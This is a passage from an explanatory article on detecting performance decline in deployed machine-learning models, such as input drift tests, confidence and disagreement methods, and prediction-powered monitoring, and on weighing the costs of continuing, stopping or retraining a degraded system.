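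The labels can be unreliable too, because many operators use another language model to grade the answers. If the grader becomes more lenient, the agent's failure rate will seem to fall. *Who Drifted* addresses this by testing the grader separately on a stream of reference items. In the paper's main comparison, about one item in five was used for this test, and the operator has to pay for those extra gradings as long as monitoring continues.

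## How is decline detected when true outcomes are missing?

An operator without labels can still see a model's inputs and outputs. But tests on the inputs cannot detect a change in P(y|x), the chance of an outcome given the inputs, if the inputs themselves stay the same. Suppose a model diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever, and 80% of those patients had flu last winter. This winter just as many patients have a fever, but only 20% of them have flu. The model is now wrong about 80% of them, although its inputs look the same as before.

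Collecting more inputs doesn't make up for missing outcomes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that even unlimited unlabelled data show only how common each kind of input is, not which outcomes go with it.

### Why every method needs an assumption

The same visible change in the inputs can occur with different error rates. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the old data, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Shadows appear on the X-rays of 180 of them and of 80 of the other 800 patients, so the model makes 100 mistakes. Later, 500 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow. The table gives two possible explanations.

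| Per 1,000 patients | Old data | New data if a shadow means the same risk as before | New data if pneumonia is more common but looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 260 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 360 | 500 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 167 | 100 |

The middle column shows covariate shift and the last shows label shift. An operator who sees only the X-rays can't tell which shift has occurred, so the error rate could be 16.7% or 10%. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the model, operators can work out its accuracy on new data only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(y|x).

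If the operator assumes covariate shift, the usual method is importance weighting, which reweights the old labelled cases so that they match the new inputs. Here each old X-ray with a shadow counts 500/260 times and each of the others 500/740 times, which gives the 167 mistakes. The method works only if the old data include every kind of case that appears in the new data.

If the operator assumes label shift, they can calculate the new prevalence of pneumonia from the share of X-rays with a shadow. A shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so if half of all X-rays show one, half the patients have pneumonia. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to calculate a margin of error for such estimates. This margin widens as the number of possible outcomes grows.

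### Comparing old and new inputs

Input tests check whether new data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For age, it calculates the share of earlier patients and the share of new patients below each age, and finds the largest gap between the two. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients and 28% of the new ones are under 60, and this 12-point gap is the largest. With 200 patients in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least 13.6 points about 5% of the time, so a test that uses this threshold doesn't raise an alarm. With 1,000 in each group, the threshold falls to about 6.1 points, so the same 12-point gap raises an alarm.

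As with error counts, a larger window makes the test more sensitive but takes longer to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports this trade-off for two monitoring tools used on aerial and satellite images. Running the test added further delay.

The operator can also detect changes in combinations of inputs by training a second model to tell old cases from new ones. The operator then tests it on equal numbers of old and new cases that weren't used in training. If the data haven't changed, it should do no better than chance. If it classifies 62 out of 100 cases correctly, the data have probably changed, because random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

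Treating these alarms as signs of decline assumes that changed inputs mean worse predictions, and often they don't. With large samples, the tests also detect differences too small to matter. Between two groups of 100,000 patients, a rise of 0.2 years in average age can be statistically significant. Testing many inputs adds false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues used hospital data with about 900 inputs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 45 even if nothing had changed.

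The researchers also tested their method, which looks for disagreement between models, on a harmless shift in the data. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on later half-years up to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and their method raised fewer false alarms than the tests they compared it with.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

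A calibrated model's probabilities also give an estimate of its accuracy. If it makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence, about 150 of the 200 should be right. This estimate depends on the model still being calibrated on the new data, but Garg and colleagues note that deep neural networks are rarely calibrated on data from a new source.

Corrupted inputs can even raise the estimated accuracy. In the earlier lactate example, replacing a missing result with zero cut a very ill patient's predicted risk from 40% to 2.7%, so the model's confidence that the patient would not deteriorate rose from 60% to 97.3%. If the original 40% was right, the estimated accuracy for 100 such patients would rise from 60% to 97% while the true accuracy stayed at 60%.

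Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't take the probabilities at face value, called Average Thresholded Confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on old labelled cases that it wasn't trained on. Suppose it is 85%.
2. Find the confidence level that 85% of those cases exceed. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. Count how many new cases exceed 0.70. If 74% do, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

The method can still work when a model is always too confident, because it doesn't require a confidence of 0.70 to mean that the model is right 70% of the time. The operator only has to assume that the share of cases with confidence above the cut-off still matches the accuracy. In tests on image and text datasets, with shifts that included corrupted pictures and new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

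The researchers acknowledge that their method must also fail on some shifts. In the flu example, the model's confidence wouldn't change, so the estimate wouldn't either. In the lactate example, more patients would exceed the cut-off, so the estimate would again be too high.

### Looking for disagreement between models

Disagreement methods compare several models that fit the training data equally well, and treat differences between their predictions on new data as a warning that the predictions have become unreliable. Suppose the training data cover only adults aged 18 to 52. One model might learn that risk rises steadily with age, and another that it rises faster and faster. Their predictions could match for nearly everyone in the training data but differ for an 85-year-old.

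Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M (short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), has three stages:

1. The developer trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The average gives the model's prediction.
2. The software takes a batch of familiar cases, draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from those ranges, and records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
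3. After deployment, the software does the same with a batch of new cases. In the main tests, it raised an alarm if the highest disagreement was in the top 10% of the recorded values.

The last stage needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping old patient records on the monitoring system.

The researchers prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method that searches every model with a low enough error on the original kind of data. The guarantee covers predictions with two possible outcomes and assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If the shift is harmless, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level plus an amount that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the shift is harmful and the highest possible disagreement is greater on the new data, this version will very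 probably detect the shift, given enough cases.

But when a harmful shift doesn't raise the highest possible disagreement, the method detects the harm hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many new cases it checks. Starting with a more accurate model makes this less likely. The practical version samples the alternatives instead of searching them all, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

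The proof also defines a shift as harmful if some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old. Such a rise in disagreement shows that accuracy may have fallen but doesn't prove that it has. The paper gives a condition under which the rise would prove a fall, but no real shift can meet it, because the rise would have to be at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions. By the paper's definition of distance, the rise can't exceed that distance.

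The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets with known declines. The table shows how often three methods detected the decline from 50 new cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training after deployment.

| Change in the data | Model trained to tell old cases from new | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from different hospitals | 98% | 82% | 69% |
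| New photographs chosen to resemble the old ones | 4% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 59% | 96% | 99% |

The input test did best on the heart patients but almost never detected the subtle change in the photographs. D3M detected at least 99% of the declines on all three datasets when it had 200 cases, but with 50 its results for heart patients varied widely between training runs. D3M's figures are also somewhat favourable, because the researchers counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data and kept starting new runs until ten had qualified. An operator would have to check the false-alarm rate in the same way before relying on the monitor.

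### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

An operator who can get a few labels doesn't have to rely on assumptions of this kind. In Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on noisy pictures, a helper model labels the many cases without true labels, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. The correction comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If the monitor tracks the error rate, the estimate is:

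estimated error rate = w × H(unlabelled) + T(labelled) − w × H(labelled)

H is the share of cases where the deployed model's output differs from the helper's label, and T is the share where it differs from the true label. The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the helper.

Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the helper on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it disagrees with the helper on 14% and with the true label on 20%. With w equal to 1, the estimated error rate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18%. The helper misses some of the model's errors on the labelled cases, so the formula adds 6 points to the 12%.

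The correction is right on average even if the helper is poor, but a poor helper makes the estimate less precise. With figures like these, an estimate from the 100 true labels alone would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The combined estimate is typically off by about 3 points if the errors the helper identifies match the true errors fairly well (a correlation of 0.7), and by about 5.3 points if they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues therefore use earlier data to adjust w, where a w of 0 means relying on the true labels alone.

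The monitor raises an alarm the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking, and its limit on false alarms holds however bad the helper is. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of current cases, so the method suits tasks where an expert can label a case immediately, for example by reading one X-ray in every 16. If staff send the expert only the difficult cases, the correction will be wrong.

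Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method raised one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the helper, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

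In a test with noisy pictures, a monitor without true labels never raised an alarm during the study period. Its guarantee also depends on an assumption about how often its substitute for the true error is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues say such assumptions are hard to check.

An operator who needs reliable results for every type of case may have to collect many true labels. Han and colleagues studied models that return a short list of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital uses such a model for ten diagnoses and wants each diagnosis to be listed for at least 90% of the patients who have it. To be 95% sure of meeting that target for all ten, the hospital needs at least 57 labelled cases of each diagnosis with their method. With fewer, the method has to put that diagnosis on every patient's list, which is safe but gives the doctor no useful information. If 1% of patients have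 a diagnosis, the hospital would have to label about 5,700 randomly chosen patients to find 57 cases.

### Has the population changed, or has the pipeline broken?

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the people a model serves from a fault in the pipeline that records data about them. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If customers listen less, more of them will probably leave. But if the pipeline fails to match listening records to customers and enters zero instead, recorded activity falls in the same way even though nobody has become more likely to leave.

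Before retraining, the operator needs to know whether the population has changed or the pipeline is faulty. Suppose 10% of customers are truly inactive and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of active customers. The pipeline then records zero activity for half of all customers, chosen at random. As a result, 55% of customers appear inactive, and only about 19% of them leave. A model retrained on these records would assign inactive customers a 19% risk. After engineers repaired the pipeline, the model would still assign 19% to customers whose real risk is 60%. Leest and colleagues didn't test retraining, but they say that a population change may call for it, while a pipeline fault may need a repair at its source.

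The same mistake also makes estimates of current performance inaccurate. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and assigns them the old outcomes, on the assumption that only the recorded values have changed. The researchers used both methods to estimate the streaming model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing customers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

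| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline recorded zero for half of customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened at once, the operator would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed.

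Counterfactual model testing recreates both changes on old data with known labels:

1. Use the pipeline's own records to find out what has changed. These might show that a customer's age is missing in 60% of current records or that the activity figures are a week old.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data, including the way the pipeline fills in missing values.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected.
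4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels. The result is an estimate of current performance.
5. Undo one fault and run the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a model that predicted loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error when values were missing.

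The researchers also followed the streaming model for 12 weeks, with five simulated faults and labels that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a large share of records lacked customer profiles, but restoring them would have improved the F1 score only a little. Correcting a mix-up in payment types would have helped more. In week 9, fixing an error in currency units would have helped by far the most. A version of the test that ignored changes in the population estimated that this fix would do slight harm.

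A repair doesn't always improve the F1 score. In week 12, updating the old activity figures would have lowered it because the model would have missed more departing customers, even though a larger share of its warnings would have been right.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The simulated faults didn't cause the fall, and the researchers don't know what did. Reweighting can reproduce only population changes that show up in its inputs, and it assumes that customers with similar inputs haven't changed in other ways.

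Leest and colleagues simulated every fault and, in the main tests, assumed that the operator had identified it. With four faults at once, the estimates improved as the operator identified more of them. The researchers didn't test what happens when an operator identifies the wrong fault and haven't yet tried the method on a live system.

### What an operator can conclude

| Method | What an alarm or low estimate supports | What a reassuring result can miss |
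|---|---|---|
| Input test | The inputs have changed | A change in outcomes with the same inputs |
| Confidence estimate | Accuracy has probably fallen, if confidence still tracks it | Errors that the model makes with high confidence |
| Disagreement (D3M) | The new cases are ones on which equally good models differ | Errors that the alternative models share |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | The average error rate has passed the limit, within the chosen false-alarm rate | A decline too recent or too small for the number of true labels |
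| Counterfactual testing | Known faults are reducing performance by roughly the estimated amount | Unidentified faults and changes in how similar people behave |

An alarm from an input test or a disagreement method justifies an investigation but not, on its own, retraining the model or switching it off. The operator should first check the pipeline for faults, which retraining won't repair, and then label a random sample of recent cases. The absence of an alarm isn't enough to show that the model still performs as intended, unless the operator has good reason to believe the monitor's underlying assumption.

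An operator may need only a few labels to confirm a large decline. In the flu example, a clinic could send ten randomly chosen patients with a fever for a laboratory test. If 20% of such patients now have flu, there is an 88% chance that three or fewer will test positive. At last winter's rate of 80%, that chance would be less than 0.1%.

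## When is a degraded system still better than the alternative?

Once an operator has confirmed a decline, the choice until engineers finish the repair is between the degraded system and its fallback. The degraded system may still be the better of the two. Comparing it with how well it used to work shows how much a repair could gain, but not whether to keep it running, because the old performance won't be available until the repair is finished.

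*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) similarly argues that a new model doesn't have to be perfect, only better than what the organisation does now. In its example, a system meant to reduce pretrial detention led to a smaller and more equitable detained population than the rule court services already used to set priorities. The paper adds that many organisations resist measuring their current practice because the results are often embarrassing. This also matters when deciding whether to stop using a model, because an operator may have monitored the model for years without ever measuring how often its own staff get the same cases wrong.

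### A rule for continuing or stopping

Let e be the model's current error rate and h the fallback's error rate on the same cases. Let c be the cost of an error and f the fallback's extra cost per case. The expected cost per case is e × c with the model and h × c + f with the fallback, so continuing is cheaper when:

e × c < h × c + f

Dividing both sides by c gives the limit on the model's error rate:

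e < h + f/c

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims, and each error costs $500. Staff could sort the claims by hand with an error rate of 8%, at an extra cost of $15 per claim. The degraded model is still cheaper than manual sorting if its error rate is below 8% + 15/500, or 11%.

| | Error rate | Cost of errors per claim | Extra cost per claim | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model when approved | 6% | $30 | $0 | $30 |
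| Model after a mild decline | 9% | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| Model after a severe decline | 14% | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| Staff | 8% | $40 | $15 | $55 |

The insurer should keep the model running at 9%, even though it then makes 50% more errors than it used to and slightly more than the staff would. At 14%, the staff should take over.

The value of h has to reflect how the fallback would really operate. If the staff normally sort a few difficult claims and suddenly have to sort all of them, their error rate might rise to 13%. The limit would then be 16%, and even the model with a 14% error rate would be the better choice.

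Switching can also have a one-off cost, such as $30,000 to train temporary staff and change the software. When the model's error rate is 14%, using the staff saves $15 per claim, so the insurer needs 2,000 claims to recover the $30,000. At 100 claims a day that takes 20 days, so switching saves money only if the repair takes longer than 20 days.

Engineers often can't say how long a repair will take. In that case, the insurer could run the model for another 2,000 claims and switch if the repair still isn't ready. At worst, it would lose $30,000 on avoidable errors and then spend $30,000 on switching. The $60,000 total is twice the extra cost of the best choice in hindsight.

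### When misses cost more than false alarms

The rule treats all errors as equally costly, but failing to flag a sick patient usually does more harm than checking a healthy one. Net benefit takes this difference into account:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones and n the number of people. The threshold p is the risk at which action becomes worthwhile. For a patient at exactly that risk, the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm:

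p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

If p is the lowest probability at which someone would act, the harm of acting needlessly is p/(1 − p) times the benefit of acting when it is needed. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, give the example of a 20% threshold, where one true positive is worth four false positives. A doctor with that threshold would do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures and recommends a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, as essential to report.

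In the earlier example of an alert system, the condition became rarer while sensitivity stayed at 80% and specificity at 95%. If staff think it worthwhile to act at a risk of 10%, a false alert does one-ninth as much harm as a correct alert does good:

- at a prevalence of 2%: 0.016 − 0.049/9 ≈ +0.0106
- at a prevalence of 0.5%: 0.004 − 0.04975/9 ≈ −0.0015

Turning the alerts off has a net benefit of zero. The model hasn't changed, but it has been worse than no alerts since prevalence fell below about 0.69%.

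*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains a simpler check, which is that net benefit is positive exactly when the share of alerts that are correct is higher than the threshold p. In the example, that share fell from 24.6% to 7.4%, below the 10% threshold. An operator can therefore tell whether the system is better than having no alerts by following up only the patients it flagged. Comparing it with acting on everyone also requires outcomes for the unflagged patients, because the system is better only if the share of them who have the condition is below p.

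Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if p, the risk at which staff would act, doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of the action. If staff would act at a risk of 5%, the net benefit at the lower prevalence is about +0.0014, so the same alerts are worth keeping. At Vanderbilt, about 0.7% of flagged patients in the broader group (one in 136) were true cases, so the suicide-risk alerts for that group are worthwhile only if staff would screen a patient with a 0.7% risk. Davis and colleagues say that this workload may still be feasible, but that the hospital should include it in its cost-benefit analysis.

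Like an error rate, net benefit can mislead when staff prevent the predicted outcome. If prevalence is still 2% but treatment prevents 70% of the events behind the 1,600 correct alerts, the records will show only 480 correct alerts out of 6,500, or 7.4%. The calculated net benefit is then negative even though the alerts have prevented 1,120 events. An operator who looked only at the share of correct alerts couldn't tell this success from the fall in prevalence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

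### When poor calibration does harm

Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. They simulated models that ranked patients with varying accuracy, at event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, and then distorted the predicted risks without changing the ranking. Poor calibration always reduced net benefit, but only some kinds of miscalibration made a model harmful.

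A model that overestimated risk could be worse than treating no one if the treatment threshold was above the event rate. Hoessly explains that such a model also flags patients whose real risk is too low to justify treatment. A model that underestimated risk could be worse than treating everyone if the threshold was below the event rate, because it missed patients who needed treatment. Models whose predictions were too extreme could fail in both ways. Models whose predictions were too close to the average lost some of their value but were never harmful. Poor calibration generally did less damage when the model ranked patients well or the threshold was close to the event rate.

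Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model that predicts whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. They built it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and applied it to 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The model still ranked the new patients moderately well, but at thresholds between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming that nobody had benign tissue. A surgeon who would leave the tissue in place only if it was at least 70% likely to be benign would have done better to operate on everyone than to use the model. Recalibration removed the harm, but it was tested on the same patients used to recalibrate the model, so it may work less well elsewhere.

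A similar problem appears in published results for a widely used heart-disease score. A version modified for use in the UK overestimated patients' ten-year risk. At treatment thresholds of about 20% risk or higher, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating nobody.

A model can pass this test and still need repair. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite a poorly calibrated model that was better than both treating everyone and treating no one, but could have done much more good after recalibration. They count that lost benefit as clinical harm too. This is a reason for an operator to repair the model, but not to switch it off during the repair.

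### Where the rule is hard to apply

The operator rarely knows the error rate exactly. If the insurer checks 200 claims and finds 18 errors, its best estimate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Leest and colleagues point out that the size of a visible fault isn't enough to show whether the degraded system is still better than the alternative either.

More labels can be worth far more than they cost. Suppose the insurer thinks error rates of 9% and 14% are equally likely, expects the repair to take 10,000 claims and can switch at no cost. The average of the two rates is 11.5%, so it should switch to the staff. But if the true rate is 9%, switching wastes $10 per claim, or $100,000. Knowing the true rate first would therefore save $50,000 on average. Checking 400 claims at $20 each would cost $8,000 and identify the right rate about 94% of the time.

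#### Rare catastrophes

An average cost per error can hide a very small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a degraded model that recommends drug doses causes one death in every 20,000 cases, and doctors working without it cause one in every 200,000. If the operator values a life at $10 million, deaths cost $500 per case with the model and $50 without it. That $450 difference would outweigh even a large difference in ordinary errors.

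Ordinary monitoring can't measure such a risk. After 3,000 cases without a death, a rate of one in 1,000 is still plausible. The operator would need about 60,000 cases without a death to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 20,000. It shouldn't collect that evidence by running a system it knows to be degraded. The operator has to judge the risk from what it knows about the fault and from tests that can't hurt anyone.

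#### Errors that fall on one group

A model with an acceptable average error rate can still be much worse than the fallback for one group. Suppose the insurer's model is wrong about 27% of claims written in a second language, which make up a tenth of the total, and 7% of the others. Its overall error rate is 9%, below the 11% limit. If the staff are wrong about 8% of both kinds of claim, the insurer should give them the second-language claims and keep the model for the rest. This lowers the average cost from $45 to $37 per claim and the error rate on second-language claims from 27% to 8%.

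Restricting the system's use is harder when the system can't identify the affected cases, or when the fallback is also worse for that group. Davis and colleagues write that hospitals still need guidance on whether and when a loss of fairness should lead them to pause a model.

An operator can also use only one kind of answer from a model. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulated using AI to sort medical images, where a confident but wrong "all clear" could do severe harm. Ignoring all the AI's negative readings made the expected benefit up to 61% higher than with the AI alone. The percentage depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a real operator could consider the same restriction if degradation mainly caused the model to miss cases.

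#### Errors that happen together

Replacing many people with one model can cause many errors at once. Suppose 1,000 staff each handle one case a day and are independently wrong 8% of the time. They will usually make between 63 and 97 errors a day. A faulty model with the same average error rate might be right for weeks and then get all 1,000 cases wrong in one day. If the operator can correct only 100 errors a day, each error on the bad day does more harm because people wait longer for a correction. The operator should use a higher value of c for errors that occur together.

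Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two people are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about the same case only 0.64% of the time. If both rely on a model with a 9% error rate, they can both be wrong 9% of the time.

#### Costs that fall on other people

An operator that counts only its own losses will keep a system running too long. If the insurer bears $50 of the $500 cost of an error and its customers bear the rest, the insurer's private limit is 8% + 15/50, or 38%, while the limit based on everyone's losses is still 11%.

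Counting those losses doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose them. The customers may not have agreed to a higher risk of error, and the insurer keeps the $15 it saves on each claim. One response is to ignore the insurer's savings, which lowers the limit from 11% to the staff's own error rate of 8%. The insurer would then have to stop using the model with a 9% error rate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the EU's AI Act, suggests that an AI system might sometimes need to perform better than the procedure it replaces, because people may find its decisions harder to contest and because it may be biased.

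*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses the view that systems which predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them are so flawed that they should be presumed illegitimate. On that view, the operator should withdraw such a system even when it makes fewer errors than the fallback.

### Should the operator stop as a precaution?

The argument for a precautionary stop is that, early in an incident, nobody may know how many cases are affected or whether performance is still declining. The operator can restart a system that it stopped unnecessarily, but it can't undo a death caused by leaving it running. It may also be tempted to believe whichever estimate favors continuing, because continuing usually saves it money.

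A cautious insurer might therefore run its model only if the highest plausible error rate is below the limit. With 18 errors in 200 claims, that rate is about 14%, so the insurer would stop using the model, whereas an insurer that relied on the best estimate of 9% would keep using it.

The main argument for keeping a degraded system running is that stopping it can also hurt people. In *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration recognises that action against a faulty device can have unintended effects, such as a shortage of equipment that patients need, according to the National Law Review. Mezher (2016) reports in *New Guidance Details FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework for Device Compliance, Enforcement Decisions* that the agency made the same point about recalls and withdrawals in the draft version.

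The alert system shows how much benefit an unnecessary stop can lose. Suppose the operator suspects that prevalence has fallen from 2% to 0.5% but isn't sure. If it has, turning off the alerts gains about 0.0015 in net benefit per person. If it hasn't, turning them off loses about 0.0106, seven times as much. Stopping is better on average only if the operator is at least 87% sure that prevalence has fallen.

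An operator that is cautious about the model's error rate also has to be cautious about the fallback's. If the insurer's estimate for its staff came from 16 errors in 200 claims, their true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. An operator that assumes a high error rate for the model and a low one for the staff replacing it will stop the model too often.

A precautionary stop is most justified when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the operator has good evidence that the fallback is tolerable. It is also easier to justify when a few hours or days of investigation will show how bad the fault is, because the stop will then be short. The insurer doesn't face severe, irreversible harm, because continuing at 14% costs only $15 more per claim than switching, and switching at 9% costs only $10 more than continuing. It can therefore reasonably choose the option with the lower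 expected cost.

### When retraining is worth the cost

The operator can also retrain the model. Suppose retraining would bring the insurer's error rate from 9% back to 6%, saving $15 per claim. If collecting data, training and testing cost $50,000, the new model has to stay at 6% for about 3,300 claims to recover that cost.

A drift detector doesn't make this calculation. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of a property firm whose customers ask its model only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, a detector may trigger retraining even though the firm's answers would hardly improve. They therefore estimate a staleness cost, the increase in the model's expected errors on current requests due to changes in the data since training. The operator expresses the cost of retraining in the same unit, for example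 as equal to 150 wrong answers.

Their method, CARA, has three versions. The first retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data. The table compares the first version with ADWIN, a standard drift detector, on three real datasets, with results averaged over a range of retraining costs.

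| | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the best possible: CARA | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Cost above the best possible: ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Cost above the best possible: never retraining | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Accuracy: CARA | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Accuracy: ADWIN | 72% | 62% | 80% |
| Times retrained: CARA | 2.4 | 27.7 | 16.6 |
| Times retrained: ADWIN | 20.0 | 24.0 | 43.2 |

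CARA came much closer to the lowest possible cost, but its average accuracy was lower than ADWIN's on all three datasets, despite the abstract's claim of better accuracy. On the forest types dataset, the gap was 14 percentage points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how heavily the operator weighs errors. The comparison also favours CARA somewhat, because the researchers measured cost with the same staleness formula that CARA minimises. A much simpler rule, which retrains whenever the current staleness cost exceeds the cost of retraining, did almost as well, with costs 11%, 9% and 26% above the lowest possible.

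Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to forecast whether a new model would be worth having. They add up the error rates over a series of periods and charge a fixed amount, α, for each retraining:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and each error costs $500, getting them all wrong would cost $500,000 a month, so a $50,000 retraining gives an α of 0.1. An improvement of 3 percentage points would then have to last a little over three months to cover the cost of retraining, as in the earlier calculation.

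The method uses the record of a few earlier models to predict the error rates of the current model and of models the operator hasn't trained yet. Because so few examples are available, it uses a simple linear regression and tracks how uncertain its forecasts are. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total cost with and without retraining, and chooses the option with the lower estimate. Each estimate is the level that the cost should stay below 95% of the time.

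The researchers also give a formula for when retraining can't be worthwhile. Let T be the number of periods ahead and L the most that the error rate can differ between one period's model and the next on the same data. The best number of retrainings is at most:

T − √(α/L)

With eight periods, an α of 0.9 and an L of 1 percentage point, the result is below zero, so the operator shouldn't retrain at all. The formula isn't reliable when retraining is so cheap that α is smaller than L. Retraining in every period can then be the best choice, but the formula gives a limit below T.

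In tests on seven datasets, the method had the lowest total cost on six, though the abstract claims all seven. CARA did slightly better on flight delays, and the differences on some of the other datasets were tiny. On electricity prices, when the retraining cost was set low (an α of 0.1), the method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 66% for CARA. The best schedule, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. When the retraining cost was set high (an α of 0.9), the method almost never retrained, which was close to the best choice. The drift detectors retrained equally often in both cases because they don't take cost into account.

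Models that perform equally well at first can need retraining at different times. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* projected that a neural network's net benefit would fall from 0.9035 to 0.8808 on the study's scale, while that of a model based on decision trees would fall from 0.9051 to 0.8962. The researchers judged only the neural network's decline clinically significant.

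Automatically updating a degraded model can also make it worse. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a hospital that finds a cancer model poorly calibrated because its laboratory grades tissue differently from the laboratory at the hospital where the model was built. If the laboratory is about to adopt the other hospital's method, the original model will soon be well calibrated again, and recalibrating it now would make it wrong after the change. They accept that a hospital may lack the time and data to find the cause first, but argue that even a partial explanation helps.

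Both retraining methods choose only between an old model and a new one, so the operator still has to compare the chosen model with the fallback. If retraining cut the insurer's error rate from 14% to 12%, the new model would be better than the old one, but the staff would still be better than either.

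## How can a system run in a reduced mode or stop safely?

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going into a state that does no harm, which usually means stopping. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, at least for a while. Graceful degradation is between the two, with the system giving up functions in steps and keeping the most important ones longest.

Whether a system should be fail-operational or fail-safe depends mainly on how long it needs to reach a harmless state. An aircraft in flight has no such state until it lands, which may take hours, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It has to keep steering and braking for those ten seconds, and after that it can be fail-safe. A lender can safely switch off a loan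 model at once if the surrounding software holds applications instead of approving or refusing them all by default, though applicants will wait longer.

The robotaxi company Cruise graded its cars' faults on a five-step scale. Cruise (2024) published the scale in a filing to California's utilities commission, as part of an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

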